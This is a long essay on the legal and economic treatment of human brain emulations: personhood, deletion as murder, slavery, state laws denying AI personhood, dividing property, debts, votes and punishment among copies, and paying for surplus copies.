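Companies routinely draft standard terms that customers accept without bargaining. Marinotti and Lubin point out that in California unequal bargaining power isn't enough to undo such a contract, because the terms must also be unfairly harsh. A court that sees Nathan as data won't find the terms harsh, because it sees nobody there to suffer from them. Since the contract takes away his legal personhood, he also can't challenge it or sue if the company breaks its own promises.

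The argument about contracts is persuasive, but the one about copyright needs revising after *Thaler*. If an upload isn't human, the stories he writes by himself have no author under American law, so the company couldn't own the copyright in them either. It would still control who could see them, because they would be on its servers. Nathan was a legal person with an estate before the scan, so his executor could ask a court to set aside terms he accepted on his deathbed. That might protect him better than any claim of his own.

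The firm's agreement with O has no executor, because O was already an emulation when it signed the deletion clause. If emulations aren't legal persons, O couldn't make a contract, so the clause has no legal force. The firm wouldn't need it, because an owner may erase its own software. But the firm also couldn't enforce any promise by O to keep secrets or not to work for competitors.

### A dead original and a living copy

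Most American states follow a 1981 model statute that counts a person as dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. A person whose brain has been sliced clearly meets that test. A laboratory that began slicing while the woman was still legally alive would risk a murder charge, and her consent would be no defence.

Once her death certificate was issued, her marriage would end and her house would go to her heirs. Alexander and colleagues cite the United Nations' definition of legal identity, which begins with the registration of a birth and ends with a death certificate. The first emulation would remember having a name, a spouse and a bank account, but none of them would legally be hers.

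*The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) considers what would happen if the law treated an upload as the same person as the original. There would be nothing to inherit, because the upload would keep the original's house, debts and seat on the board. If the original's body were alive but in a coma, switching off its life support could count as suicide, euthanasia or something like disposing of a diseased organ after a transplant. Existing law avoids these questions by tying legal identity to the body, which is bad for the emulation but makes it clear who owns the property.

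Muzyka describes several kinds of status that a legislature could choose for uploads:

| Status | What the law would protect | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Nothing; an owner may play, freeze, rewind or erase the upload | It may delete the 900 |
| Human remains | Respectful treatment, as for an urn of ashes | It might have to stop using the lawyers, but they gain no rights |
| Some rights without personhood | Safety from harmful alteration; disposal only as the law allows | It may keep using them, with rules on deletion |
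| Full person | Everything a human has | It can't own or delete them |

Muzyka thinks the second status could drive anyone insane, though it sounds kind, because a family might switch a dead relative on for birthdays and holidays and off again afterwards. He finds the third quite plausible, because lawyers tend to assume that a person has a body and human parents. He compares uploads with this status to livestock and to the Roman description of a slave as a talking tool. The third status would be better than the first as a temporary measure, but it has an ugly history as a permanent one, and it would suit employers so well that they might lobby to keep it.

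Muzyka suggests three arrangements for an upload whose original is still alive. The upload could stay paused until the original dies. It could spend three to five years under the original's guardianship, like an adolescent. Or it could become an independent adult immediately, like a grown-up child of the original, with the same surname and a different first name. The last seems the most sensible for a mind that wakes up with 40 years of experience. Guardianship would give the original power over somebody whose interests might soon conflict with her own.

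### Would deletion be murder?

English judges still use Sir Edward Coke's seventeenth-century definition of murder, which covers the unlawful killing of "any reasonable creature" in being. In *Legally Human?*, Lawrence and Brazier (2018) ask whether this definition could protect three kinds of "novel being": radically enhanced humans, conscious artificial intelligences, and organisms built from synthetic DNA. "Reasonable" has traditionally meant human, but Coke may have meant able to reason.

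Lawrence and Brazier imagine two distant descendants of one man. Both are cleverer than he was, Zara because of ordinary evolution and good schools, and Ava because of biotechnology. They argue that it would be nonsense to call Zara human and Ava not, so Ava is a reasonable creature. An artificial intelligence would probably not count as one, since it has no human ancestors and no biology. They think the law should change, because the power to reason matters more than how somebody looks or came to exist. They see a strong case for giving such beings the rights to life, liberty and freedom from inhuman treatment that the European Convention on Human Rights gives to "everyone".

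They don't discuss emulations, and the emulated lawyer falls between Ava and the machine. Her character and memories come from a human being by an unbroken causal chain, but she has no human DNA and no body. She would also fail the test of being born alive, which an English judge described in 1991 as breathing through one's own lungs.

A 2000 case about conjoined twins weakens her position further. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate two baby girls when the operation would certainly kill the weaker one, Mary. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, described Mary's brain, heart and lungs as useless for all practical purposes, yet he held that the law of murder protected her because she was alive and human. English law therefore protects a living human body whatever the state of its mind. The lawyer can think well but has no living body, so a court would have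 to abandon that test before it could convict anybody of murdering her.

A criminal trial would be a bad place to make that change. The first manager prosecuted could fairly say he had no warning that erasing a file might be murder, and judges are rightly reluctant to extend serious crimes retroactively. Protection is more likely to come from a statute, or from a civil case brought before the deletion.

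### Slavery

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that "no one shall be held in slavery or servitude", and a 1926 treaty defines slavery as exercising the powers of an owner over a person. The firm copies the lawyers, sets their hours, keeps their earnings and plans to destroy them. If the lawyers are persons, the firm seems to exercise all the powers of an owner over them.

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution also bans slavery, without specifying who can be a slave. In 2011 campaigners sued SeaWorld under it on behalf of five captive orcas. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, ruling that the amendment protects only persons. The emulated lawyer would face the same objection, but she would have stronger arguments against it than the orcas had and could make them herself.

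In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), Hubbard argues that an artefact should have a legal right to own itself if it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of self and a plan for its life, and can live with others on terms of at least mutual self-interest. A faithful emulation of a contract lawyer would easily pass this test. No court has adopted it, and Hubbard limits it to self-ownership, leaving aside whether such beings should vote or hold office.

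If the lawyers won their slavery claim, they could not be sold, and they could quit work even while in debt. In 1911 the US Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that in effect punished workers for quitting before they had paid off an advance on their wages. A lender who had financed a copy's hardware could still sue her for the money but couldn't force her to work off the debt.

### State laws against AI personhood

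At least nine American states have passed or considered laws that deny legal personhood or consciousness to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho acted first, in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah. Tennessee joined them on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The legislators had chatbots in mind, and Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the sponsors' concerns. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma as saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would".

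None of this was about emulated humans, but a court would start with the words of the statute.

| State | Status | Wording | Would it cover the lawyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Law | A person is not "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill | Software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Almost certainly |
| Missouri | Bill | The federal definition, which refers to "human-defined objectives" | Probably |
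| Idaho | Law | "Artificial intelligence" and inanimate objects | Arguable |

Tennessee's law is the clearest. The state defines criminal homicide as the unlawful killing of another person, so by excluding software from "person" the legislature has probably ruled out a murder charge for deleting an emulation. According to Legilist's *SB 837* (2025), the original draft would also have defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate removed that part. The emulated lawyer might argue that she is a human mind running on software, just as other people run on neurons, but even a sympathetic judge would find it hard to ignore the words "a software program" in the statute.

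The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes". It would also void their marriages, bar them from running companies and give everything they earn to whoever deploys them. The bill covers anything *capable* of simulating human thought, which includes a faithful emulation even if it reproduces thought rather than merely simulating it.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill, borrows a federal definition that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The same wording appears in the Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026). This definition fits the lawyer whether or not she is human, although its drafters were obviously describing something else. She could say that she sets her own objectives,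 but if she is human, as she claims, those objectives are human-defined. If she isn't, the firm's human managers still tell her which leases to check.

Under Idaho's law, she could argue that her intelligence is natural, because it evolved and developed in a human brain, and that only the hardware is artificial. The firm would reply that in that case she is an inanimate object. Neither description fits her well, so a judge could rule either way.

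Oklahoma's House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill appears to have stalled. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April, and in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) counted Oklahoma among the states that had held back.

The Regulatory Review mainly objects that none of the nine laws and bills has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It suggests that they should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review. Either would be an easy improvement, because the sponsors mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and they could do that without permanently deciding what software can feel. An animal rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it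 takes a decision away from the courts. State laws can't override the federal Constitution, so if a federal court held that the Thirteenth Amendment protects emulated humans, Tennessee's definition couldn't keep them enslaved.

### Stolen copies

Hanson has also worried about piracy. Someone who copied the lawyer's file could run as many copies of her as he had computers for, and nobody at the firm would notice anything missing.

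If an emulated lawyer is property, the law treats pirating her as a loss to the firm that owns her, though it isn't straightforwardly theft. In 1978 an English court acquitted a student who had read an exam paper in advance, because information isn't property that anyone can steal. The pirate could still face charges for hacking or for taking trade secrets. If her file did have copyright, an American court could also order the pirate to destroy the infringing copies, so the copies would be worse off being found than staying hidden.

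If an emulated worker is a person, the main victims of piracy are the pirated copies rather than the firm. Each copy is held captive from the moment it starts running, so the crime is closer to kidnapping than to copying software. The police would need to free the copies instead of wiping the disks, and the state would have to decide where they should live and who should pay for their hardware.

"Lena", a 2021 short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that anyone could run. The scan leaves the original, Miguel Acevedo, alive, and at first he controls who may copy it. When people start sharing it without his permission, he goes to court, but American judges rule that he has no right to control how others use it. The scan becomes a standard tool for research and routine labour, and its users learn what to tell each new copy to make it cooperate.

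The ruling in the story is plausible, because a court that followed *Moore* could hold that Acevedo lost control of his brain image much as Moore lost control of his cells. Today, a real Acevedo could use privacy law against a company that held his data, or sue somebody who traded on his name and voice. Tennessee, which denies that software can be a person, also passed a law in 2024 to protect people's voices from AI imitation. But these rights belong to the man who was scanned, not to the copies, who would be doing the work.

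### What each side could claim today

The firm could claim the machines, the disks and probably the drafts. It could keep the saved state secret and sue anyone who took it. In most places it could delete all 900 emulated lawyers without a court's permission, because the law would treat this as deleting old files.

The strongest legal obstacle to deletion would come from the firm's clients. The lawyers' memories contain a year of instructions, negotiations and advice. American courts can punish a company for destroying electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit. If one of the 900 had negotiated a lease that was now in dispute, deleting her might count as destroying evidence. This rule would protect her only as a document, and only until the case ended.

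To act in her own right, the lawyer would have to ask for something like habeas corpus, the order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. A human would probably have to apply on her behalf, as campaigners have done for animals. Lawrence and Brazier describe two such cases in New York. In 2014 a court refused to free a chimpanzee called Tommy because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. The next year a judge refused an application for two other chimpanzees, but acknowledged that legal personhood isn't necessarily the same as being human. An Argentine court had meanwhile recognised an orang-utan, Sandra, as a non-human person with some basic rights.

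The reasoning in Tommy's case helps the lawyer because she can bear duties and has spent a year carrying them out for clients. But in 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to release an elephant called Happy, holding that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. The lawyer would therefore have to prove that she is human, and under present law she would probably lose.

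She might do better to ask only that the firm keep her latest state while the case is pending, which a judge could order without deciding whether she is a person. Judges often order people to leave things as they are during a case if acting first would do irreparable damage. Deletion would do such damage, and storing a paused lawyer costs the firm fairly little. In Tennessee the firm would argue that software can't be a party to a case, so she would need a client, or the scanned woman's executor, to bring it for her.

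## How to divide property, votes, debts and punishment among copies

Suppose a legislature makes all 1,000 lawyers legal persons. Each remembers opening the same savings account and marrying the same man. O, the lawyer at the moment the firm saved her state, had savings of 1,000 units (a unit might be $100), one vote and a debt of 3,000 units on the house where her husband lives. A few months after the copying, copy A steals 500 units from a client. Sandberg raised similar questions in his interview with Live Science, asking whether a contract or a marriage would bind every copy and whether an inactive backup should get a share of the property.

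A legislature could treat the copies as separate persons who share equally whatever O had. It could treat the whole copy family, meaning everyone copied from one original, as a single legal person. Or it could let the original keep everything, with the copies starting with whatever she gives them. Under this last rule, O would have had to name one of the 1,000 lawyers as her successor beforehand, because the firm started them all from one file and none of them is the original.

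| | Separate persons | Family as one person | Original first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of 1,000 | 1 unit each | 1,000 units in common | 1,000 for the successor, nothing for the other 999 |
| Mortgage of 3,000 | 3 units each, or all jointly liable | The family owes 3,000 | The successor owes 3,000 |
| Marriage | 1,000 wives, or none | The husband has the family as his wife | The successor is the wife |
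| Vote | 1,000 votes | 1 vote | 1 vote |
| A's theft of 500 | A alone is liable, with 1 unit to her name | All 1,000 are liable | A alone is liable, perhaps with nothing |

*Copy Rights* (Sandberg, 2001) describes several ways the law could treat copies. It was written for Orion's Arm, a shared science-fiction setting, but it works well as a set of legal proposals. In some of its jurisdictions, copies form a kind of corporation with equal say over their shared property, which they can divide by ordinary legal means if they fall out. In others, only the collective has rights, so illegally erasing one copy counts only as vandalism.

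### Savings, the mortgage and the marriage

Equal shares seem fair to people who all remember earning the money, but later copying can dilute them. The firm still has the saved state and could start another 1,000 lawyers from it next year. They would remember the same account, and if they were given equal shares, every existing lawyer would lose half of hers. The division therefore has to happen once, at the first copying, and whoever starts a later copy should provide for her. Giving all the money to the original also prevents dilution, but it leaves 999 middle-aged women with no money on their first morning, when they can't afford to refuse whatever work the firm offers.

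Debts are easier to abuse. If each of the 1,000 copies owed only her own 3 units of the mortgage, deleting 900 copies would leave the bank able to claim the house and only 300 units, instead of the house and 3,000. A dishonest original could also borrow heavily, copy herself, and leave the savings with one copy and the debts with another, who then goes bankrupt. Joint liability prevents both tricks. The bank could pursue any surviving copy for the whole 3,000 units, though it could collect them only once, and the copies could settle the shares among themselves. Joint liability is fair for debts older than the copying, because every copy remembers taking out the loan, but it would be unfair for a loan that one copy took out afterwards.

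Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders might prefer to lend to a copy family as a whole, or might refuse credit to anyone whose relative had deliberately defaulted. Such a refusal would be hard on honest copies but not irrational, since a lender who has seen one copy cheat has learned something about the character of the others.

The marriage can't be shared like money. If each of 1,000 wives could divorce the husband and take half of what he had left, ten divorces would leave him with less than a thousandth of it. Treating the family as his wife would bind him to 1,000 women who may disagree about whether to stay married. If O had carried on, it would make sense for her to remain the wife. Since she didn't, the marriage should continue only if he and one of the lawyers both want it to. The others will lose a husband who hasn't died or quarrelled with them, and property rules can do little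 to help with that.

### The price of a vote

If every copy can vote, anyone with enough hardware can buy an election. At the invented price of $15,000 a year used earlier, a copy costs about $1.71 an hour to run. Somebody could start 100,000 copies of a loyal supporter and give each an hour to vote for about $171,000.

A participant in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, worried that people would copy themselves just before an election and merge again afterwards. Merging may be impossible, but pausing the copies after the vote would work nearly as well. Another participant proposed that copies should wait before they can vote, as children do. But for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, an 18-year wait would take less than a week if measured in her own time, and she would live through 18,000 years if it were measured by the calendar.

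In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that one vote per emulation "works badly" and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, though it would need intrusive monitoring. As noted in the discussion, speed weighting would also let the rich buy votes, because speed costs money.

A better proposal from the same discussion is to divide the original's vote. Each of the 1,000 lawyers would have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody would gain voting power by making more copies. This is also better than giving the family a single ballot, because 600 lawyers could cast 0.6 of a vote one way while the other 400 cast 0.4 the other way.

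Splitting one vote equally among 1,000 copies of a lawyer raises two difficulties. If a dead copy's share went to the surviving copies, deleting 900 lawyers would multiply each survivor's voting power by ten, so the share should lapse instead. The second difficulty is that after 20 years the lawyers may have little in common except their youth, yet they would still share one vote, while 1,000 humans would have 1,000.

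### Equal payments and unlimited copying

Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that three widely accepted principles conflict once minds are cheap to copy: equal votes, freedom to reproduce, and public payments that don't discriminate, such as a basic income that the state regularly pays to everybody.

Suppose a country has 10 million humans and spends $300 billion a year on the payment, which gives each of them $30,000. A copy who costs $15,000 a year to run can live on half her payment, so she costs her family nothing. Copying pays for itself until there are 10 million copies and the payment has fallen to $15,000. If hardware then becomes cheaper and a copy costs only $1,000 a year, copying pays for itself until there are 300 million recipients with $1,000 each, which is too little for a human to live on.

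Shulman and Bostrom also consider sharing out the money according to how much good it does. That would favour digital minds even more if they were cheaper to keep alive. Copies would soon outnumber everyone else, so if they had equal votes, they could also decide the size of the payment and the laws of property. To prevent this, the state would have to favour humans or restrict copying.

Shulman and Bostrom test whether a restriction would be fair by asking if we would accept it for ourselves. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably make them share their votes with the duplicates. This is a good argument for limits on anybody who can copy themselves quickly, but it doesn't justify giving emulations less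 simply because they are emulations.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) later added that a state might give less political power to illegally mass-produced copies, to avoid rewarding the crime. But the copies would then lose votes because of something done to them. *Ideas wanted* contains a harsher proposal, under which an illegal copy would take over her maker's property and rights. Critics there replied that 100 illegal copies would get only a hundredth each, and that an emulation might not care which of her copies ended up with the property and rights.

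In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers points out that equal treatment needn't mean equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A government could similarly pay humans more than digital minds because humans need more to live on.

He is right about the rate of payment, but the total can still exceed the budget. If every human needs $20,000, the 10 million humans take $200 billion, and the remaining $100 billion supports at most about 6.7 million copies at $15,000 each. Paying according to need could also work against humans. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheap to keep. On the earlier figure of 20,000 rented processors, one emulation would cost $350 million a year, enough to support about 17,500 humans.

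Mathers also accuses them of confusing two claims. One is that a digital mind might turn resources into well-being more efficiently than any human, and the other is that there might be a great many digital minds. Ease of copying supports only the second. This is a fair criticism of how they classify digital minds, but it does not affect their argument about votes and payments, which depends only on how many digital minds there are.

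Paying each family a fixed sum would remove the incentive to copy. The 1,000 lawyers would get $30,000 between them, or $30 each. Hanson objects in *The Age of Em* that redistribution between families takes from poor individuals and gives to rich ones. Suppose 1,000 copies have 1 unit each and a woman who never copied herself has 500. The copies' family has 1,000 units, twice as much as hers, so the copies would have to give to her. A reader of Hanson's blog made the same point about humans, noting that we still give charity to the poor members of large families.

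### One copy's crime

A has only 1 unit, so fining her cannot recover the 500 she stole. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that the law could hold all the copies responsible for what any one of them did, preferably by fining them, and that the copies could insure themselves against each other. He called this "viable, though perhaps not optimal".

The victim would be much better off, because the family has 1,000 units. But the fine would hardly deter A, because even if it emptied the family's account, she would lose only 1 unit, the same as if the court fined her alone. Collective fines work mainly by giving the other 999 a reason to watch her. Medieval England used a similar system called frankpledge, in which groups of about ten men had to produce any member accused of a crime or pay a fine.

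Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They argue that a penalty that falls on the wrong agent deters nobody, and propose AI-run companies that would own money and computing power. The AIs in charge would then have good reason to audit their subordinates.

If each lawyer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing 500 units each year, the family could expect one theft a year, and fair insurance would cost each lawyer half a unit, or $50. But insurers rely on risks being independent, and copies are likely to give in to the same temptations. If they all found the same loophole in the firm's accounts, 50 might steal in one month. An insurer would therefore need to cover many families, and would probably charge a lawyer more if she refused monitoring.

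None of this justifies sending the other 999 to prison. Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies to one person at different times, and note that copies might resemble each other more closely than a man of 60 resembles himself at 20. But we hold the man of 60 responsible for a crime he committed at 20 because it is in his past, however much he has changed, and A's theft isn't in any other copy's past. Bostrom and Shulman's argument is stronger for groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Such people don't fear prison, so a court may have to threaten the goal itself, or whoever created the group.

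A crime committed before the copying *is* part of every copy's past. Suppose O had committed a fraud that carries five years in prison. If the copies split the sentence, each would serve less than two days, and offenders would routinely copy themselves to avoid punishment. Five people who rob a bank together each serve a full sentence, and each copy should too, although the victim should be repaid only once.

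A could also try to shed her guilt by reverting to an earlier state. She hides the money where O would think to look, arranges for somebody to restart the old saved state, and deletes herself. The new lawyer, like Schwitzgebel's restored parachutist, has no memory of the missing months. She should have to return the money, as innocent people who receive stolen goods generally do, but it would be wrong to imprison her for a decision she never made.

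Frequent backups would make the trick less useful. Hanson thinks that archived copies could help courts establish what somebody knew and intended. If A's state was archived every five minutes, investigators could find out roughly when she formed the plan. A lawyer restored from a later point would remember arranging her own escape, so she could hardly claim to be innocent. The court could also restart A from just after the theft and try her. If pausing doesn't end a person's life, restarting her is much like reviving a suspect who has taken an overdose. Running several copies of her so that each could serve the sentence would still be wrong.

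### Life inside the family

One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion described a "citizen unit", which would be treated as a single legal person whether it contained one individual or a billion copies. Each unit would have a fixed income and a fixed number of votes. It would answer for its members' crimes and could govern itself however it liked, even as a dictatorship. If it made too many copies, it would have to kill some, which the participant considered nobody else's concern.

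Another participant objected that if a unit may kill its members without penalty, it may presumably abuse them too. Banning abuse but allowing killing wouldn't help much, because a dictator could threaten to kill anyone who disobeyed. There is also no obvious line between a nearly exact copy, who could neither leave nor refuse to die, and a child raised in the unit, who could do both. In the firm's case, the 100 lawyers who kept their jobs could delete the other 900 to save on hardware, and the law would treat the deletions as a domestic matter.

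The proposer replied by adding to the proposal. Protective services could move abused members to foster units. Copies who had become different enough could apply to leave, up to a yearly quota tied to economic growth, and would run very slowly or not at all while they waited. A unit could have a right to split every so many years, and members could join another unit willing to take them.

These would help, but the quota is a serious weakness because a member in danger can't wait for the economy to grow. She should be able to leave at once with her share of the property and her fraction of a vote, since this takes no property or voting power from outsiders. The quota makes more sense for deciding when copies who have lived apart for many years should get full votes.

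### Shares and protections

The rules differ because some rights are shares of something limited and others aren't. A thousand people with equal claims on 1,000 units get one unit each, and each additional vote makes every other vote count for slightly less. But one person's right not to be killed doesn't weaken anyone else's.

Treating the copies as separate persons is therefore best for protecting their lives, their freedom from torture, their right to quit a job, and their right to a trial for their own acts. It is also best for whatever each lawyer earns or borrows after the copying. Treating the family as a unit is better for what O left behind. Sandberg's corporation suits the savings and the house, joint liability suits the mortgage, and a divided vote prevents people from gaining votes by copying themselves. Compensation for crimes could come from the family or its insurer, but only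 the guilty should go to prison. Putting the original first works best for a marriage or a job, which can't easily be divided, provided there is an original and the other party agrees.

Law already mixes rules in this way. Some countries tax married couples jointly, but husband and wife vote separately, and neither goes to prison for the other's crimes. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds it doesn't fit. That may be true of stranger minds, but the lawyers are copies of a human one, so most of the declaration, though not its promise of equal votes, would fit them unchanged. A surplus lawyer might have a thousandth of a vote and $100, but as strong a right as anyone else not to be deleted.

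## What to do with a copy whose work has ended

The firm has no contracts for the 900 surplus lawyers to draft, whatever rights they have. It could find them other work, run them without work, run them slowly, pause them, or delete any who agree to be deleted. It may one day also be able to merge their memories into a colleague's.

At the invented prices used so far, running a lawyer costs $15,000 a year and storing her costs $20,000. These prices can't both hold at the same date, because a running lawyer takes up memory too. The storage price is for present hardware, on which running her would take 20,000 processors and cost about $350 million a year, or about 17,500 times as much as storing her. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, notes that computing and memory have become cheaper at roughly similar rates. If that continues until a lawyer costs $15,000 a year to run,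 storing her will cost about 86 cents a year, and storing all 900 will cost less than $800.

| Choice | Cost per lawyer | What she keeps | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | About $513, once | Everything | Nobody hires her |
| Run on at full speed | $15,000 a year | Everything | The money stops |
| Run at one-thousandth speed | About $16 a year | Everything, but she lives only nine hours a year | Isolation, and disasters she has no time to see coming |
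| Pause | About $0.86 a year | Everything up to the pause | Nobody restarts her |
| Merge into a sibling | Unknown | Perhaps some memories, in somebody else's head | Damage to both sets of memories |
| Delete | Nothing | Nothing since her last save | Nobody can undo it |

### Finding them work

The computing for a 300-hour course costs $513. A lawyer who took a new job and had $5,000 a year to spare after paying for her hardware could repay that in about five weeks, and Hanson expected lenders to finance copies who meant to learn a new trade. At 41 she is still young for an emulated worker. But as with Shulman's obsolete programmers, an employer would rather train one copy and duplicate her. Retraining is therefore most promising where a lawyer's own past year matters, for example if one of her clients wants her on its staff.

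The firm could also share the remaining work among all 1,000 lawyers. It could keep about 100 running at any time, pause the rest, and wake each one when her own clients call. This would take no more computers than keeping only 100 lawyers, storage would add less than $900 a year, and every client would still deal with somebody who knew the file. Each lawyer would run for only about a tenth of the time she does now, so her human friends would seem to age ten times as fast, but many people would still prefer that to redundancy.

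### A fund that never runs out

Somebody has to pay for the lawyers who find no work. Let c be the monthly cost of running a lawyer at her working speed, s the fraction of that speed at which she retires, and r the monthly return on a retirement fund of size P. The fund lasts for ever if each month's return, r × P, covers that month's cost, s × c. So

P = s × c ÷ r.

If the fund earns 5 percent a year, its monthly return r is about 0.0042, and running a copy at full speed indefinitely requires a fund equal to 240 months of running costs. Hanson supposes that an economy of emulations would double every month. If the fund grew as fast, r would be about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

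| | Return of 5% a year | Economy doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 240 months' cost: $300,000 each, $270 million for 900 | 1.44 months' cost: about $1,800 each, $1.6 million for 900 |
| One-thousandth speed | 0.24 months' cost: $300 each, $270,000 for 900 | About one hour's cost: $1.80 each, $1,600 for 900 |

The return has to be what remains after inflation and fees. At 2 percent a year, full speed takes 600 months' cost.

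Relying on the right-hand column would be rash, because Hanson expects monthly doubling to last only a year or two. The fund spends everything it earns, so it would still hold only 1.44 months' cost when the boom ended, and it would run out about six weeks later, whatever speed it was paying for. If the boom lasted a year, a slightly larger deposit would prevent this. Any amount above 1.44 months' cost would double every month, so 1.5 months' cost at the start would grow into the 240 months' cost that she needs afterwards. If the boom lasted only three months, she would need about 31 months' cost at the start.

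The formula also leaves out storage, which costs the same at any speed. Including it raises the fund needed at one-thousandth speed from $300 to about $317. At 1/17,500 of full speed, storage costs as much as computing, so slowing her down further saves little. Hanson used Grace's figures for the brain's memory and computing needs and estimated a far lower floor, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth of human speed and a range from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth. Grace writes that "immortality looks a lot like dying", since at the middle speed a thousand years would pass in about three seconds of the lawyer's time.

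The most serious omission is risk. Suppose war, fraud or fire has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying the fund or the machines. The lawyer then has 100 calendar years left on average. At full speed she would experience all 100 years, but at one-thousandth speed she would experience about five weeks. Hanson accepts that instability limits the lifespan of slow retirees, however cheap they are to run. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars and expropriations started to happen on digital timescales, even an ordinary human lifetime would include an implausible number of them.

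### One day a year

Hanson's typical worker runs a thousand times faster than a human, so she could retire among humans by slowing down a thousandfold. The firm's lawyers already work at human speed. If one of them slowed down by the same factor, a friend's one-minute phone message would seem to her to last six hundredths of a second.

The firm could give her the same nine hours a year, at the same cost, by pausing her for most of the year and running her at full speed for a day. She could then hold a conversation. A single computer could run all 900 lawyers in turn for nearly ten hours each, so the firm would need 101 computers instead of 100. A fund of about $315,000 would pay for the extra computer and the storage indefinitely. The lawyers would never meet one another unless the firm rented 900 computers for the same day. Because a year would pass between one day and the next, each lawyer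 would outlive all her human friends within a few months of her own time.

She might prefer to stay paused and let the money grow. At 5 percent a year, $300 would take about 142 years to become $300,000, enough to run her at full speed for ever. If the price of computing also halved every three years, the wait would be about 25 years. With the same 1 percent yearly risk, she would have a 78 percent chance of surviving the 25-year pause and a 24 percent chance of surviving the 142-year one.

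### What can happen to a paused lawyer

Sandberg asked in an interview with Gizmodo whether we should pull the plug on an emulation or store it indefinitely. An emulation who is stored and never woken loses the same future as one who is deleted. Her custodian always has a financial reason to keep her paused, because storing her for another year costs 86 cents and running her for a year costs $15,000. Before pausing her, the firm should therefore choose a date to wake her, name the person who has to do it, and set aside the money to run her afterwards.

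After a 25-year pause, her legal knowledge would also be out of date, and her friends would have retired or died. Yearly visits would let her adjust gradually and decide each time whether to carry on.

Theft is worse for a paused lawyer than for a running one, because she can't notice it or protest until the pirates wake her. Giulio Prisco hoped to reach the age of uploading by having himself frozen. In a comment printed with *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he imagined waking up chained to a metal chair that glows white-hot whenever he slows down. The firm could help protect the lawyer by encrypting her copy and dividing the key among five custodians, so that any three could start her together but no two could. But if three of the five lost their parts, nobody could ever wake her.

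A saved lawyer's custodian might also go bankrupt. In the 1970s the Cryonics Society of California, which froze people in the hope of reviving them, ran short of money after some customers' families stopped paying, and it let the bodies in its vault at Chatsworth thaw. Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, now takes payment in advance and keeps money for its patients' care in a separate trust. Unlike a frozen body, the lawyer's file would also have a resale value, so the custodian's creditors could sell it to whoever would pay most for a trained worker. A trust that owned both the file and the money for its upkeep would protect her from those creditors, provided the law let it refuse to sell.

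### Merging

Hanson assumes that, in the period he describes, owners will be able to start, stop, copy, erase and change the speed of an emulation, but not combine one person's memories with another's. Under that assumption, the firm couldn't preserve part of a surplus lawyer's year by merging her memories into one of the 100 lawyers it keeps.

Merging would be difficult because A's and B's experiences could change the same synapse in opposite directions. Suppose a synapse had strength 0.5 when the firm saved O's state, and A's experiences raised it to 0.6 while B's lowered it to 0.4. Averaging the two strengths gives 0.5, as does adding both changes to the original, so either method erases what both lawyers learned there. Memories are spread over many synapses that also store other things, so conflicts like this would be everywhere after a year, though there might be few after a minute.

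Even if merging worked perfectly, reducing 1,000 lawyers to 100 would give each remaining lawyer ten years of experience for every calendar year. Each of them would have to agree to that, and the surplus lawyers would have to decide whether being merged counted as surviving. For now, the surplus lawyers could write good notes for their colleagues, which would preserve much of what the clients value but very little of what the lawyers themselves value.

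### How much to store

Under a proposal in Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, developers of today's most advanced AI systems would ideally keep the full final state of every copy they stop. If that costs too much, they should keep enough to reconstruct it exactly, such as the original model, the random numbers and everything a user typed. Failing that, they should keep as much as they can. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of the running budget on this may be reasonable. The firm spent $15 million running its 1,000 lawyers last year, so 0.1 percent would be $15,000, about 20 times what it costs to store the 900.

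Exact reconstruction would be useful for short-lived copies, because the firm could keep one saved state and a recording of what each copy saw and heard, instead of every copy's final state. An hour of video takes a few gigabytes, while a full state takes petabytes. But the firm could recover a copy's final state only by running her through the hour again, which would repeat any suffering in it.

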